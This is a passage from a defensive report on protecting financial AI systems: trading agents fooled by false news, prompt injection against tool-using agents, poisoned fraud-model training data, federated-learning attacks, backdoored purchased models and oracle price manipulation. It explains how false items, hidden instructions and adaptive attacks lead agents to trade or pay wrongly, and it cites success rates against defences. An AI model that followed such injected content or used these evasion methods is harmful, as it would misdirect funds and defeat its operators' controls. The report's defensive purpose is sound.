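A filter could look for signs of fabrication instead, but persuasive fakes share many features with real news. When Wang and Saxena removed either the source attribution or the urgency from a false item that had always worked, its success rate fell to zero. A filter that blocked attributed, urgent reports would stop this item, but it would also block much of the news that the agent most needs to read. The result comes from one stock, with five runs for each wording, so it doesn't show how much these features usually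 matter.

Filters can also screen out machine-written text. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested this defence on programs that estimate the probability of an event from news articles. A filter that removed unusually predictable text caught every fake article while blocking 5% of genuine ones. When the researchers generated the fakes differently, it caught only 31%. The fakes that got through pushed 67% of the forecasts they targeted across the 50% mark. The programs used small models (7 or 8 billion parameters), and larger ones may be harder to mislead, but the filter's weakness doesn't depend on which model reads the articles afterwards.

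Even a good filter can do more harm than its detection rate suggests, because fakes are rare. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 genuine items and 5 fakes in a day. A filter that catches 90% of fakes and has a false-positive rate of 5% would block an average of 4.5 fakes and 50 genuine items, so more than nine in ten blocked items would be genuine. If the filter judged each fake independently, there would still be a 41% chance that at least one got through, and one may be enough for the attack to succeed.

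Wang and Saxena recommend comparing defences at the same false-positive rate, measured on realistic news. A firm should also check which real reports its defence filters out, because missing a single profit warning could be more expensive than missing fifty repetitive market summaries.

### Larger models

Wang and Saxena replayed five of their strongest false items on five stocks, using larger models from the same company. The success rate fell from 65% for GPT-4o-mini to 44% for GPT-4o. Made-up indicators and claims that several sources agreed never changed GPT-4o's decision, because it could check them against the real indicators in its input, which contradicted them. Invented events still succeeded 93% of the time, because nothing in the input contradicted them.

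GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, did no better overall, at 45%. It resisted invented events on the two stocks it did not own, but they often changed its decisions on the three it did. Made-up indicators, which had never worked on GPT-4o, succeeded in 60% of tests. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, because the researchers could not reduce GPT-5's randomness, measured its normal decision from only three runs, and ran their null control on GPT-4o-mini.

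OpenAI has since released stronger models, and a firm should test the one it plans to use. But a model can't supply a missing fact by reasoning. If a newer model searches for confirmation before it trades, its safety will depend on whether an attacker can also influence what it finds.

The firm can defend against made-up indicators, at least, without a better model. It can calculate indicators from its own price data and use ordinary code to discard any that appear in the news.

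### More news and more cautious settings

Adding more news to the feed did not protect the agent. Wang and Saxena hid one false item among 12, 60, 120 or 240 other headlines for Apple, Google and Nvidia, and it changed the agent's decision every time. The other headlines were general market commentary, drawn from a pool of only twelve, and none contradicted the false claim. The false item described a specific event at the company, which gave the agent a reason to trade, and the general commentary did not outweigh it. Real reports denying the event might have worked better, but Wang and Saxena did not test that.

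Selecting news more strictly can make an agent easier to fool. One of Lu and Zhang's forecasters kept up to ten articles that a model had rated relevant. Another used a higher relevance threshold and kept at most five. Fake articles written about the exact question scored higher for relevance than genuine ones. On average, they made up 4.1 of the ten articles at the looser setting and 3.7 of the five at the stricter one. The stricter forecaster was more accurate without an attack, but five fakes shifted its forecasts more than they shifted the looser one's.

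A more cautious trading policy kept false news from prompting new trades, but not from stopping trades the agent already planned. On five stocks, Wang and Saxena's false items succeeded 70% of the time when the agent was told to trade aggressively, 55% at a medium setting and 28% when it was told to trade only on very clear signals. The cautious setting stopped every attack on the three stocks the agent had not planned to trade, but attacks on the two it planned to buy succeeded 70% of the time, the same as at the medium setting.

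The agent also resisted irrelevant false news on its own, changing its decision only 7% of the time when the news named a different company from the one it was considering. A firm that retrains a model on financial news should check that the model still does this.

### Analysts, aggregators and debates

Splitting the work among several LLM agents made more difference, but the effect depended on how the agents shared information. Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three multi-agent designs, using eight stocks and one false item of each type. The table shows how often the attack changed the final decision. The last column accounts for designs that look safe only because they rarely trade.

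| Design | Compared with the single agent's normal decision | Compared with its own normal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk evaluator, then trader | 28% | 31% |
| Three analysts, then aggregator, then trader | 9% | 10% |
| Three analysts who debate, then trader | 74% | 84% |

In the most resistant design, separate analysts examined the company's finances, its price indicators and the mood of the news. An aggregator combined their views into a cautious summary for the trader, in which the false story was one piece of evidence among several. In the debate design, the analysts read and answered each other for two rounds. The story spread among them, and the trader treated their agreement as confirmation. At least one agent repeated the false story in every run of all three designs, so the protection came from the trader declining to act on it.

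The 9% figure is incomplete evidence for the aggregator, because an agent that ignored every dramatic report would also score well. Wang and Saxena estimate that the aggregator blocked almost no legitimate decisions, based on its agreement with the single agent on all eight stocks when the news was benign. But only one of those eight decisions was a trade, and the comparison can't show whether the aggregator would act on a true report as startling as the false ones. A firm should test that before relying on this design, and measure the delay from the extra model calls.

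Other 2026 tests give mixed results on how much aggregation helps. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced 10% of the news that one of three analysts read and counted how often the attacker got the trade they wanted. With a central decision-maker, the rate ranged from 5.6% (pushing GPT-4.1 to sell) to 66.7% (pushing Qwen3 to buy). The higher figure covers only 45 decisions, because Qwen3 would have bought on most days without the attack. These rates aren't directly comparable with Wang and Saxena's, which count any change of decision.

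Na and colleagues also tested a majority vote among the three analysts. With this defence, false news had only a 0.7% success rate in making GPT-4.1 sell, but a 44.2% success rate in making it buy. On about 45% of the days when the attacker had something to change, at least one of the other analysts already favoured buying, so the attacker needed to persuade only one more. Majority voting is therefore weakest when the uncompromised analysts disagree.

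Without an attack, the vote was the most profitable design, beating a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.3 percentage points. A sustained campaign of false good news cut that lead to 0.3 points and the central decision-maker's lead from 5.4 points to 1.4. A firm that chose its design by past profits could therefore choose the one whose profits fall most under attack.

In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) found more consistent benefits from separating the analysts. They fed persistently negative social media posts about Apple to agents built on GPT-4o-mini. A single agent's return for November 2021 fell by 5 to 6 percentage points. When one coordinator had to argue the positive case and another the negative before a third combined them, the return fell by at most 1.3 points. The pattern held with a small Qwen model. But the test covered only one stock and one month,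 the models may have seen that month in training data, and the attacker did not adapt to the defence.

The evidence favours keeping analysts' judgements separate until they are combined, but it doesn't favour any particular design for doing this. The last agent in the chain needs special protection. When Na and colleagues tampered with the input of a risk-manager agent that also made the final decision, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack required access inside the system, but it shows why a firm shouldn't let one LLM both check the risk and give the final approval.

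### Checking who published the news

Three analysts who read the same false story have only one piece of evidence between them. A better defence would check whether the reported event happened. Wang and Saxena propose several ways to do this but don't measure how well they work.

The strictest rule is to act only on official filings or announcements signed by the company concerned. If a post says that a company has agreed to a takeover, the agent's software could look for the filing in EDGAR, the US regulator's public database. It should fetch the filing itself rather than rely on a reference number in the post, which an attacker could make up. Such a check would have exposed the false Emulex press release, which the company had not issued. A signature proves only who made the statement, so a dishonest company can still sign a lie. The rule also makes the agent slow to act on true stories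 that companies don't announce, such as a journalist's exposure of fraud.

Limiting an agent to news from an approved list of publishers is a relatively easy defense to introduce. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, five fake articles from obscure publishers pushed 74% of the targeted forecasts across the 50% mark. Accepting only the 2,000 most common publishers reduced this to 14%, about the same as the ordinary variation between runs, without making normal forecasts less accurate. When the same fakes carried approved publishers' names, the rate rose to 77%. The list is therefore useful only if the software verifies the publisher, for example by collecting the article from the publisher's own site or checking a signature.

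This check has to happen outside the model. Lu and Zhang's forecasters responded almost identically whether a fake carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure site. Wang and Saxena's agent did respond to an attribution within the text, but it had no way to verify it, so a false attribution could mislead it.

Verification can't stop a false story on a hijacked account, as in the Associated Press hoax, so a firm may also want corroboration from another outlet. Corroboration helps to the extent that the outlets obtained the story independently. Suppose each of two outlets has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying a particular false story. If their errors are independent, the chance that both carry it is 1 in 10,000, but if the second outlet automatically republishes the first, the chance is still 1 in 100.

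News agencies supply the same article to many sites, so counting sites can greatly exaggerate the evidence for a story. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena recommend tracing reports to their origin and counting all reports with the same origin as one source. None of the 15 published trading systems they reviewed both checked a story's source and looked for corroboration. New or anonymous accounts should count for little or nothing, so that an attacker can't make a story look corroborated by opening many accounts.

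Lu and Zhang tested a defence that counts articles without this check. The model made a separate forecast from each article, and the defence took the median. One fake article changed 18% of the targeted forecasts, not much more than ordinary variation. When five of about seven forecasts came from fakes, 52% changed, because the attacker controlled the median. Taking the median also made forecasts more accurate when there was no attack, so it may still be worth using, but only on articles the firm has checked for independence.

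### Smaller positions on weaker evidence

An agent that waits for confirmation can lose most of the profit from genuine news. As a compromise, it could make a small trade immediately and a larger one if better evidence arrives.

In Wang and Saxena's price replay, each false news item led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power. A rule limiting trades on any unverified item to 10% of buying power would reduce the order to $2,000. The agent would still make the wrong decision, but if the share price then moved 5% against it, it would lose $100 instead of $800.

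The cap has to apply to all unverified news together. Otherwise, eight false posts could each trigger a $2,000 order and add up to the full $16,000. Ordinary code should enforce the cap, because a model that has accepted a false story may also rate it as reliable.

Wang and Saxena suggest varying the cap with the strength of the evidence. A firm might allow 10% of buying power for an unverified post, more for a report from a verified outlet, and its normal limit once it finds an official filing. The right percentages depend on how much the firm earns from acting early. It could estimate this by replaying past news and comparing the profits the caps would have lost on true reports with the losses they would have avoided on false ones.

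Sales are harder to limit than purchases. False bad news can make an agent sell a good investment, but a cap on sales may keep it from selling one that is losing value. The firm could cap sales prompted by unverified news and use a separate rule, exempt from the cap, to trigger sales when the price falls too far.

### Protecting the agent's data, memory and account records

These defences assume that the agent knows what it owns. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when it doesn't. The test replayed one October of trading in about 100 large US stocks, starting with $5,000 and ignoring trading costs. One agent chose its own tools and steps, while the other followed a fixed sequence.

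The worst loss came from a false account record. The researchers made the fixed-sequence agent's record show the same holding at all times, so the agent kept selling shares it no longer owned. The simulation allowed short selling, which is selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The agent built up a bet against a rising market and lost 61% of its money.

The flexible agent's record always showed that it owned none of one stock, so it kept buying more, and its largest holding grew from 39% to 63% of the portfolio. A firm that watched only profits would have missed the fault because the stock happened to rise, which raised the agent's return from 7.8% to 9.8%.

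The defence follows from the experiment, because a separate log still contained the real trades. Before every order, ordinary code should get the account's holdings from the broker and compare them with the agent's record. If they differ, the code should stop new orders until someone finds out why. It can also block any sale of more shares than the broker confirms the account holds, unless the firm has deliberately allowed short selling.

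Yan and colleagues also added false trades to the file where the agents stored their past activity. This reduced the flexible agent's return from 7.8% to 1.9% and turned the other agent's 1.0% gain into a 0.2% loss. Comparing the file with the broker's list of trades would have exposed the false entries, which used real market prices and plausible times and so would have passed a format check.

In another test, a fake data tool reported that Microsoft and Apple shares had fallen by about 60% in a day. The flexible agent spent 78% of its cash on them. It sold everything the next day, when the tool reported a rebound, and a day later acted as if it still owned nine Apple shares. Comparing the prices with a second feed would have caught the false crash, and checking the account again would have shown that the agent no longer owned the shares.

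Yan and colleagues call for such checks but did not test them. Their results also come from a single month, so the losses are better evidence of how faults can spread than of how much a firm should expect to lose.

A trading agent's memory can also contain opinions, summaries and lessons, which no broker can confirm. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* cites earlier work on cryptocurrency agents in which defences against prompt injection did little once an attacker had corrupted the stored material. The firm should therefore record where each memory came from and when. Then, if a story proves false, the firm can remove every conclusion that depended on it.

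*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes an agent with several such controls that has traded simulated money at live prices since August 2026. The agent can edit its memory only through a tool that rejects instruction-like text and logs every change. It can propose new trading rules, but code prevents it from giving itself more authority. During five weeks in which changes took effect automatically, the code accepted all 56 proposals. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, which shows that a change can pass every automatic check and still be unwanted. Nobody attacked the system, so these results don't show how well the controls resist manipulation.

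The checks also missed one fault in AllPath. All four active strategies remained marked as drafts for days, with their automatic loss-cutting sales switched off, while every screen looked normal. The operator found the fault by hand and added a visible "not monitored" warning.

### Prompt injection against agents with tools

An agent that can send payments or withdraw money needs stronger protection from prompt injection than readers might infer from Wang and Saxena's 14%. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs, with hostile instructions hidden in material the agents read while working. More capable models were not necessarily safer, and safety filters designed for chatbots worked poorly. The best single defence tested was giving the agent stricter instructions about untrusted material, although this affected some models' usefulness more than others'.

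Attackers who can adapt may get around such instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Repeated attempts also help attackers. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, the attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt and 63% after a hundred.

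*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with filters. It compared fixed attacks with ones that adapted to success or failure, across ten defences and five models. One filter stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent but let 28% of the adaptive ones succeed. Of the five defences that stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent remained effective against the adaptive ones.

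Progent checks each of an agent's actions against rules, using ordinary code outside the model, rather than trying to recognise hostile text. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay an electricity bill, and the rules allow one payment of up to $200 to the supplier's known account. If hidden text in the bill leads the agent to try to send $5,000 to someone else, the code blocks the payment. Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack adapted to it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tested only a small model and one hand-written adaptive attack, so a more determined attacker might do better.

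Such rules can also block useful work. The CaMeL system tracks where each piece of information came from and limits what that information can influence. In one test, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. A bank may accept this inconvenience for payments if customers have another way to complete the blocked tasks.

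Agents are harder to protect when the user's request is vague. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to follow whatever instructions were in a document. An instruction to trade on the news is similar, because the agent's actions depend on what it reads. A rule that lets the agent buy shares also lets it buy them because of false news. Banning untrusted text from influencing any order would stop this, but it would also stop the agent from trading on most news.

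The firm can apply different rules to different actions. The agent should never be able to make a withdrawal, add a payee or change its own limits on the basis of a news item, because it doesn't need to do any of these to trade on news. It can still make a purchase in response to unverified news, within the small cap the firm has set for such purchases.

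## Protecting training data and model updates

A bank's fraud model approves each payment, blocks it or sends it to an investigator. Over the following weeks, customers dispute payments they didn't make, and investigators label cases as fraudulent or honest. The bank adds these payments to its training data and retrains the model. An attacker can poison the model at any of these steps.

| Step | Who could corrupt it | Example |
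|---|---|---|
| Decision | Anyone who can send a payment | A thief disguises a payment, the model approves it, and the bank records it as honest |
| Dispute | Customers and merchants | A customer disputes a purchase they really made |
| Investigation | Investigators or an outside labelling firm | An employee marks an accomplice's frauds as honest |
| Retraining | Engineers, data suppliers or anyone with their passwords | An intruder edits records before the next training run |

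### How approved fraud becomes honest data

Investigators mostly see the payments that the model flags, so a fraud that the model approves may enter the training data as an honest payment. Suppose 1,000 fraudulent payments share a pattern, such as a transfer to a newly opened account. The model flags 600, which investigators correctly label as fraud. It approves the other 400, and the bank retrains the model before any customers complain. The new model therefore estimates a 60% risk of fraud for such payments. If the bank blocks only payments with an estimated risk above 70%, and nothing else sets these payments apart, the new model will approve all of them. The bank will then record the next 1,000 such frauds as honest payments.

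Waiting for complaints solves only part of this problem. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that labels that are only late make a bank's estimate of its model's performance out of date, while labels that depend on the model's own decisions bias it.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated company data, shows how large the bias can be. A delivery company's risk engine had warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203, of whom 199 were thieves. But 254 of the other 456 were thieves too. The prompt recommended using this history as labels, and GPT-6 Astra did so, building a model that scored an AUC of 0.932 against those labels. The high score showed that the model closely matched the risk engine's decisions, which had missed more than half of the thieves.

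Disguised fraud may be especially likely to go unlabelled. In the simulated payments of *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5% of criminal payments received a confirmed label, and evasive ones received them at about half the usual rate. *KONTOGRAPH* deliberately built this bias into the simulation, so the figures don't measure labelling at a real bank.

### Experiments on models that retrain

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) tested poisoning on six fraud detectors that retrained every one or two weeks. The data were real transfers from an Italian bank in 2014 and 2015, with mostly artificial frauds added. The simulated attacker controlled the accounts of 30 customers for two months and could choose the amount and time of each fraudulent payment, but not its label. The payments that got past the detectors made up about 0.01% to 0.04% of all transactions.

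Without a defence, an attacker with little or no knowledge of the detector stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on the model and the attacker's strategy. With full knowledge, the attacker stole up to €1.03 million. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the detectors flagged a fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims, but often only after other payments had gone through.

These results challenge the argument by Lunghi and colleagues that fraudsters can't add enough payments to affect a model's training. But they don't settle the question, because the experiment didn't include a model that was never retrained for comparison. Some of the loss may have come from ordinary evasion, and some from the customers' profiles. The detectors counted past payments to the same recipient, so an undetected fraud could make the next one look familiar even before retraining. The simulation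 also assumed that only the detector could protect a victim, whereas real customers might notice the missing money and call the bank.

The most successful defence resembled adversarial training. The bank took real payments, changed details that a thief would find hard to copy, such as the recipient and internet connection, and kept the amount and time. It then took the altered payments that fooled the model, labelled them as fraud, and retrained the model on them. The table gives the average amount stolen by an attacker who knew nothing about the model but had seen the victims' past payments.

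| Model | No defence | Nearest-neighbour outlier filter | Training on artificial frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €186,672 | €242,523 | €1,330 |
| Random forest | €54,713 | €68,122 | €3,836 |
| Logistic regression | €256,465 | €250,027 | €62,960 |
| Neural network | €266,840 | €297,387 | €113,868 |

Outlier filters, a common defence against poisoning, did not help consistently because the thief's payments imitated the customer's normal ones. Standard adversarial training, borrowed from image recognition, increased the neural network's average loss by 13%. Training on artificial frauds worked much better, but an attacker with full knowledge still stole an average of €102,420 from the bank that used XGBoost. This training was also better at stopping a thief's first payment than later ones once the first had succeeded.

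The defence increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate payments, the larger increase would raise that to about 9%, adding about 4,000 false alarms for every 100,000 legitimate payments. A bank should therefore add artificial frauds gradually and measure the false-positive rate after each addition.

Newer experiments suggest that direct access to labels is even more dangerous. The survey by Zeng and colleagues describes a 2025 test on insurance claims in which randomly changing 5% of the labels reduced the share of fraud caught from 88% to 47%. This attack required access to the training records, which the thief in the Italian experiment did not have.

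### Recording where labels came from

The bank should begin by recording the origin of every training example. The record should show whether each label came from a dispute, an investigator, an automatic rule or the absence of a complaint, along with who entered it and any later changes. The bank can then find and remove everything that came from a dishonest employee or a compromised supplier.

Each training run should use a saved copy of the data with a hash, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. A second person should approve bulk label changes, and the bank should regularly compare the labels with the original case files. These checks can expose tampering, but not a disguised payment that the bank's own systems recorded as legitimate.

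### Waiting for labels and sampling approved payments

The bank needs more reliable labels for those payments. It can label approved payments "unknown" instead of "honest" until customers have had time to dispute them. A longer wait produces better labels but makes the model slower to learn new kinds of fraud. The bank can use confirmed frauds immediately if it adjusts for receiving them sooner than honest examples.

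The bank should also investigate a random sample of approved payments, because some customers never notice a fraud. If an attacker gets 40 payments approved and each has an independent 10% chance of being checked, the bank has about a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) of checking at least one of them. At a 1% sampling rate, the chance is only about 33%. An investigator who looks only at the payment may miss a well-disguised fraud, so the bank should contact the customer, preferably not through a device that the thief might control.

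Checking 10% of payments would be impractical for many banks. They could instead check transfers to new recipients more often than regular bills, and correct for this when training the model. If a bank checks one in ten transfers to new recipients and one in a thousand regular bills, each checked transfer should count as 10 payments in training and each checked bill as 1,000. Otherwise, the model would greatly overestimate how common transfers to new recipients are.

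*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) simulated such audits on public datasets. The system approved payments automatically only where enough recent audits showed a low fraud rate, and sent the rest to people. On one dataset of online payments, auditing 5% of payments left people reviewing 27.0% of all payments, because the system had too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% lowered that share to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6% because the audits themselves required so much human review.

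Late labels also reduced how much the system could automate, from 75.3% of a set of cryptocurrency transactions with immediate labels to 42.4% when labels arrived seven time steps late. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee today's fraud rate unless the bank assumes a limit on how quickly fraud can change. The bank therefore has to decide how old its evidence can be before it sends more payments back to human review.

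### Keeping a trusted test set

A bank also needs a test set with carefully checked labels that it never uses for training. The set should include ordinary payments, known types of fraud and randomly audited payments that an earlier model approved. Different people should control the test set and the training data, so that one corrupt employee can't alter both.

The bank should add recent cases to its test set as customers and fraudsters change their habits, but keep the older cases as a separate test. If it replaced the whole set every month, a slow attack could more easily change the test along with the model.

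### Limiting the influence of one source

Limiting the influence of each merchant, investigator or data supplier prevents any one of them from dominating what the model learns. Suppose one merchant supplies 50,000 of a million training examples. Giving each of those examples one-fifth of the normal weight would make them count as 10,000. The limit should apply to linked accounts as a group, or an attacker could avoid it by opening more accounts.

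Such limits would not have stopped the thief in the Italian experiment, who used 30 customers' accounts and made very few payments. Limiting how fast each customer's profile can change would be more useful there. For example, the bank could keep payments to a new recipient out of the profile until the dispute period ends. Paladini and colleagues did not test this, and it could produce more false alarms for customers who have moved house or changed jobs.

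### Comparing old and new models

Before releasing a retrained model, the bank should compare it with the current one on the trusted test set, with separate results for each type of fraud. Overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on a rare class. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) showed this with a model that recognised vehicles by their sound. Changing 48 training labels, 0.5% of the total, made the model mistake about 96% of trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

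Trucks made up about 3% of that data. Fraud is usually much rarer, so overall accuracy would reveal even less. The bank should instead look at payments that the old model would have blocked but the new one would approve. If many of them involve the same recipient, merchant or device, it should investigate before releasing the new model.

The bank should also compare the new model with a trusted version from several months earlier, because a series of small changes can add up. Even this comparison may give little warning. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on simple artificial data in which a slow poisoning attack caused an error rate of only 0.73% after ten rounds but 30% after fifteen. The bank should therefore test every new version, even if earlier versions passed.

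Some systems start retraining automatically. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a risk system for online shopping that does so when its main performance measure falls by 5%. This helps the system adapt to new fraud, but an attacker who can lower that measure could also influence when the model retrains. Automatic retraining is safer if the new model still has to pass these comparisons before it makes any decisions.

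### Rolling back the data as well as the model

If the bank discovers poisoning after release, it should return to a model trained before the corruption began. That model may be older than the previous version. The Italian simulation ran for two months, so the bank should keep at least several months of models, data and settings.

Restoring an earlier version of the model won't help for long if the poisoned data remains. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a system that stores examples for later training can train on the same corrupted example at every update. The bank has to correct or remove the affected records, recalculate the customer profiles that depended on them, and then retrain the model. Until then, the older model may miss recent types of fraud, so the bank will need more manual reviews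 or lower payment limits.

### Training a model with other banks

In federated learning, each bank trains the shared model on its own customers' records, and a central server combines the banks' updates without seeing those records. If the server simply averages the updates, one corrupt bank can do a lot of damage. The server can instead use a median or a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

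Suppose five banks each propose a change to the model's weight for payments to new recipients. A positive number makes the model more likely to flag these payments as suspicious. Four banks are honest, and the table shows what happens when the fifth sends an extreme value.

| Honest banks' updates | Corrupt bank's update | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | −2.00 | −0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
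| 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | +2.00 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.00, 0.05, 0.45, 0.50 | −2.00 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.00, 0.05, 0.45, 0.50 | +2.00 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The corrupt bank can move the median only between 0.10 and 0.11 when the honest banks agree, but anywhere between 0.05 and 0.45 when two of them see little of this fraud and two see a lot. An update of −0.01 would lower the median to 0.05, just as −2.00 does, and look much less suspicious.

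The median and the trimmed mean can also discard useful updates from honest banks. If only one of five banks has encountered a new type of fraud, it might send an update of 0.50 while the other four send zero. Both the median and the trimmed mean would be zero, so the other banks would learn nothing from that update.

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) simulated 20 institutions, five of them corrupt, on artificial data meant to resemble fraud. It measured performance with F1, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct and is 1 for a perfect model. Without an attack, F1 was 0.722. Under attack, it fell to 0.030 when the institutions' model updates were combined with a plain mean, and to 0.393, just over half the original score, with a trimmed mean that discarded the six highest and six lowest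 values.

Banks may add random noise to their updates to protect customers' privacy, but this makes corrupt updates harder to separate from honest ones. In Nayak's test, adding noise reduced the trimmed mean's score from 0.393 to 0.119. Encryption that hides individual updates from the server creates a similar conflict, because the server then needs more complex cryptography to sort their values.

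*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) found that robust methods of combining members' updates can't always outperform a plain mean when members' data differ enough and the attacker can only change labels. Robust methods are more useful when a corrupt member can send any update it likes. Banks should therefore compare the methods on data divided as unevenly as their real customers are.

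A patient attacker can also get past a median or trimmed mean by pushing the model in the same direction over many rounds. Zeng and colleagues describe such an attack, which reduced models to guessing on five benchmarks. The server can flag members whose updates keep pushing one way, but an honest bank with unusual customers may do the same, so a flag should lead to a review instead of automatic exclusion. Each bank should also test the shared model on its own trusted cases and keep using its old model if the new one does worse.

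### Hidden triggers in bought or downloaded models

A bank that buys or downloads a model may acquire a backdoor with it. Zeng and colleagues note that a backdoor a malicious member plants during joint training can remain after that member leaves. Ordinary tests may not reveal it, because the model behaves normally on records that don't contain the backdoor's trigger.

A digital signature can confirm which supplier a model file came from, and a malware scanner may find harmful code in it. Neither can show that the supplier trained the model honestly, because a backdoor can be stored in the same numbers the model uses for its legitimate decisions.

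Testing random combinations of values is also unlikely to find a trigger. If a model has 30 features with 100 possible values each, there are about four billion ways to choose three features and set their values. Some tools search more efficiently for a small change that flips many decisions. But changing a legitimate feature of a fraud model may have the same effect, and every model has ordinary weaknesses, so a suspicious result doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor.

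Checks on input values can block some triggers. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes one trigger that sets selected features to ten standard deviations above their average, and others that add as little as a quarter of a standard deviation. If payments average $100 with a standard deviation of $50, the first trigger would produce a payment of $600, while the smallest would add only $12.50. A limit on unusual values might catch the $600 payment but miss the $12.50 increase. An attacker can also poison the labelled examples that tabular foundation models read, which affects decisions without retraining. A bank needs to protect those examples as carefully as its training data.

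In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in a model that no practical test of the model's inputs and outputs would find. A scan that finds nothing is therefore evidence only against the kinds of backdoor it can detect.

For fraud detection and credit scoring, a bank can often avoid backdoors from a supplier by training its own decision trees on data it has checked. If it has to buy a model, it can run a simple model of its own alongside and have a person review cases where the two outputs differ widely. It should also refuse automatic updates from the supplier, since a new version could contain a backdoor that wasn't in the version it tested.

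## Making reference prices expensive to manipulate

Even a well-protected algorithm can make a bad decision if it relies on a price that someone has deliberately moved. A manipulated reference price can harm more people than false data in one trader's feed, because it can affect everyone who relies on it for settlement, lending or valuation.

Attackers usually lose money on the trades that move a price. To push it up, they have to pay more than the asset is worth, and they will probably have to sell for less later. They may accept that loss if they hold a larger position whose value depends on the price. Suppose a trader holds contracts that pay $1 million for every 1% rise in an index. If buying enough shares to lift the index by 2% loses the trader $300,000, the contracts still pay $2 million, for a net profit of $1.7 million.

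Manipulation is therefore worth attempting when

gain on the dependent position − cost of moving the price > 0

The cost of manipulating a reference price can be compared with the attacker's gain, much as Kireev and colleagues do for disguised payments. The cost includes trading losses, fees and any penalty the attacker expects. A defender can raise the cost by using a better formula for the price, or reduce the gain by limiting the positions that depend on the price.

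LIBOR, an interest rate that banks once reported every day, was very tempting to manipulate. In *Robust Benchmark Design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2014) cite an estimate that contracts covering $200 trillion depended on it, although the loan market it was meant to measure was tiny in comparison. By February 2017, one US regulator alone had fined dealers $5.29 billion for manipulating LIBOR and other benchmarks.

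### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a platform in decentralised finance (DeFi), where programs on a blockchain hold, trade and lend cryptocurrency. These programs can't look up prices from outside the blockchain, so they rely on a service called an oracle to supply them.

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself on the Mango platform so that one of his accounts held a bet on the price of more than 480 million MNGO, Mango's own token. Every one-cent rise in the price added about $4.8 million to the bet's value on paper. He then bought MNGO on the three exchanges that supplied Mango's price, and the price rose more than tenfold within about half an hour. Mango counted the paper profit as collateral, so he could borrow about $110 million of other users' cryptocurrency. He later returned about $67 million.

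The oracle correctly reported what people were paying for MNGO. Mango's mistake was to lend far more against a thinly traded token than it would cost to move the token's price.

Eisenberg called his trades a legal strategy, but in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, so he did not decide whether the trading was lawful. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because Mango had no terms of service, required no promise to repay, and measured the collateral with its own software, so Eisenberg had made no false statement.

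Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they argue that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. If they win, a platform's lack of written terms will give an attacker less protection. Mango's lack of rules already has limited legal effect elsewhere. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge assessed the alleged manipulation on other exchanges by its impact on the broader market.

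The analytics company Chainalysis estimated that DeFi platforms lost $403 million to 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, with Mango accounting for more than a quarter of the total. For 2024, the security organisation OWASP listed only $8.8 million of losses from oracle manipulation. But it separately listed $33.8 million from flash-loan attacks, in which the attacker borrows and repays a large sum within one transaction, and many of these also work by moving a price. Chainalysis and OWASP used different lists of incidents, so their figures don't show how much defences have improved, and neither source's figures cover 2025 or 2026.

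### The Jane Street case

India's market regulator, SEBI, has accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares. Options on the index pay out based on its level on the day they expire. SEBI's interim order of 3 July 2025 alleges that the firm distorted the index on 18 expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025 (Kansal, 2025, *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*).

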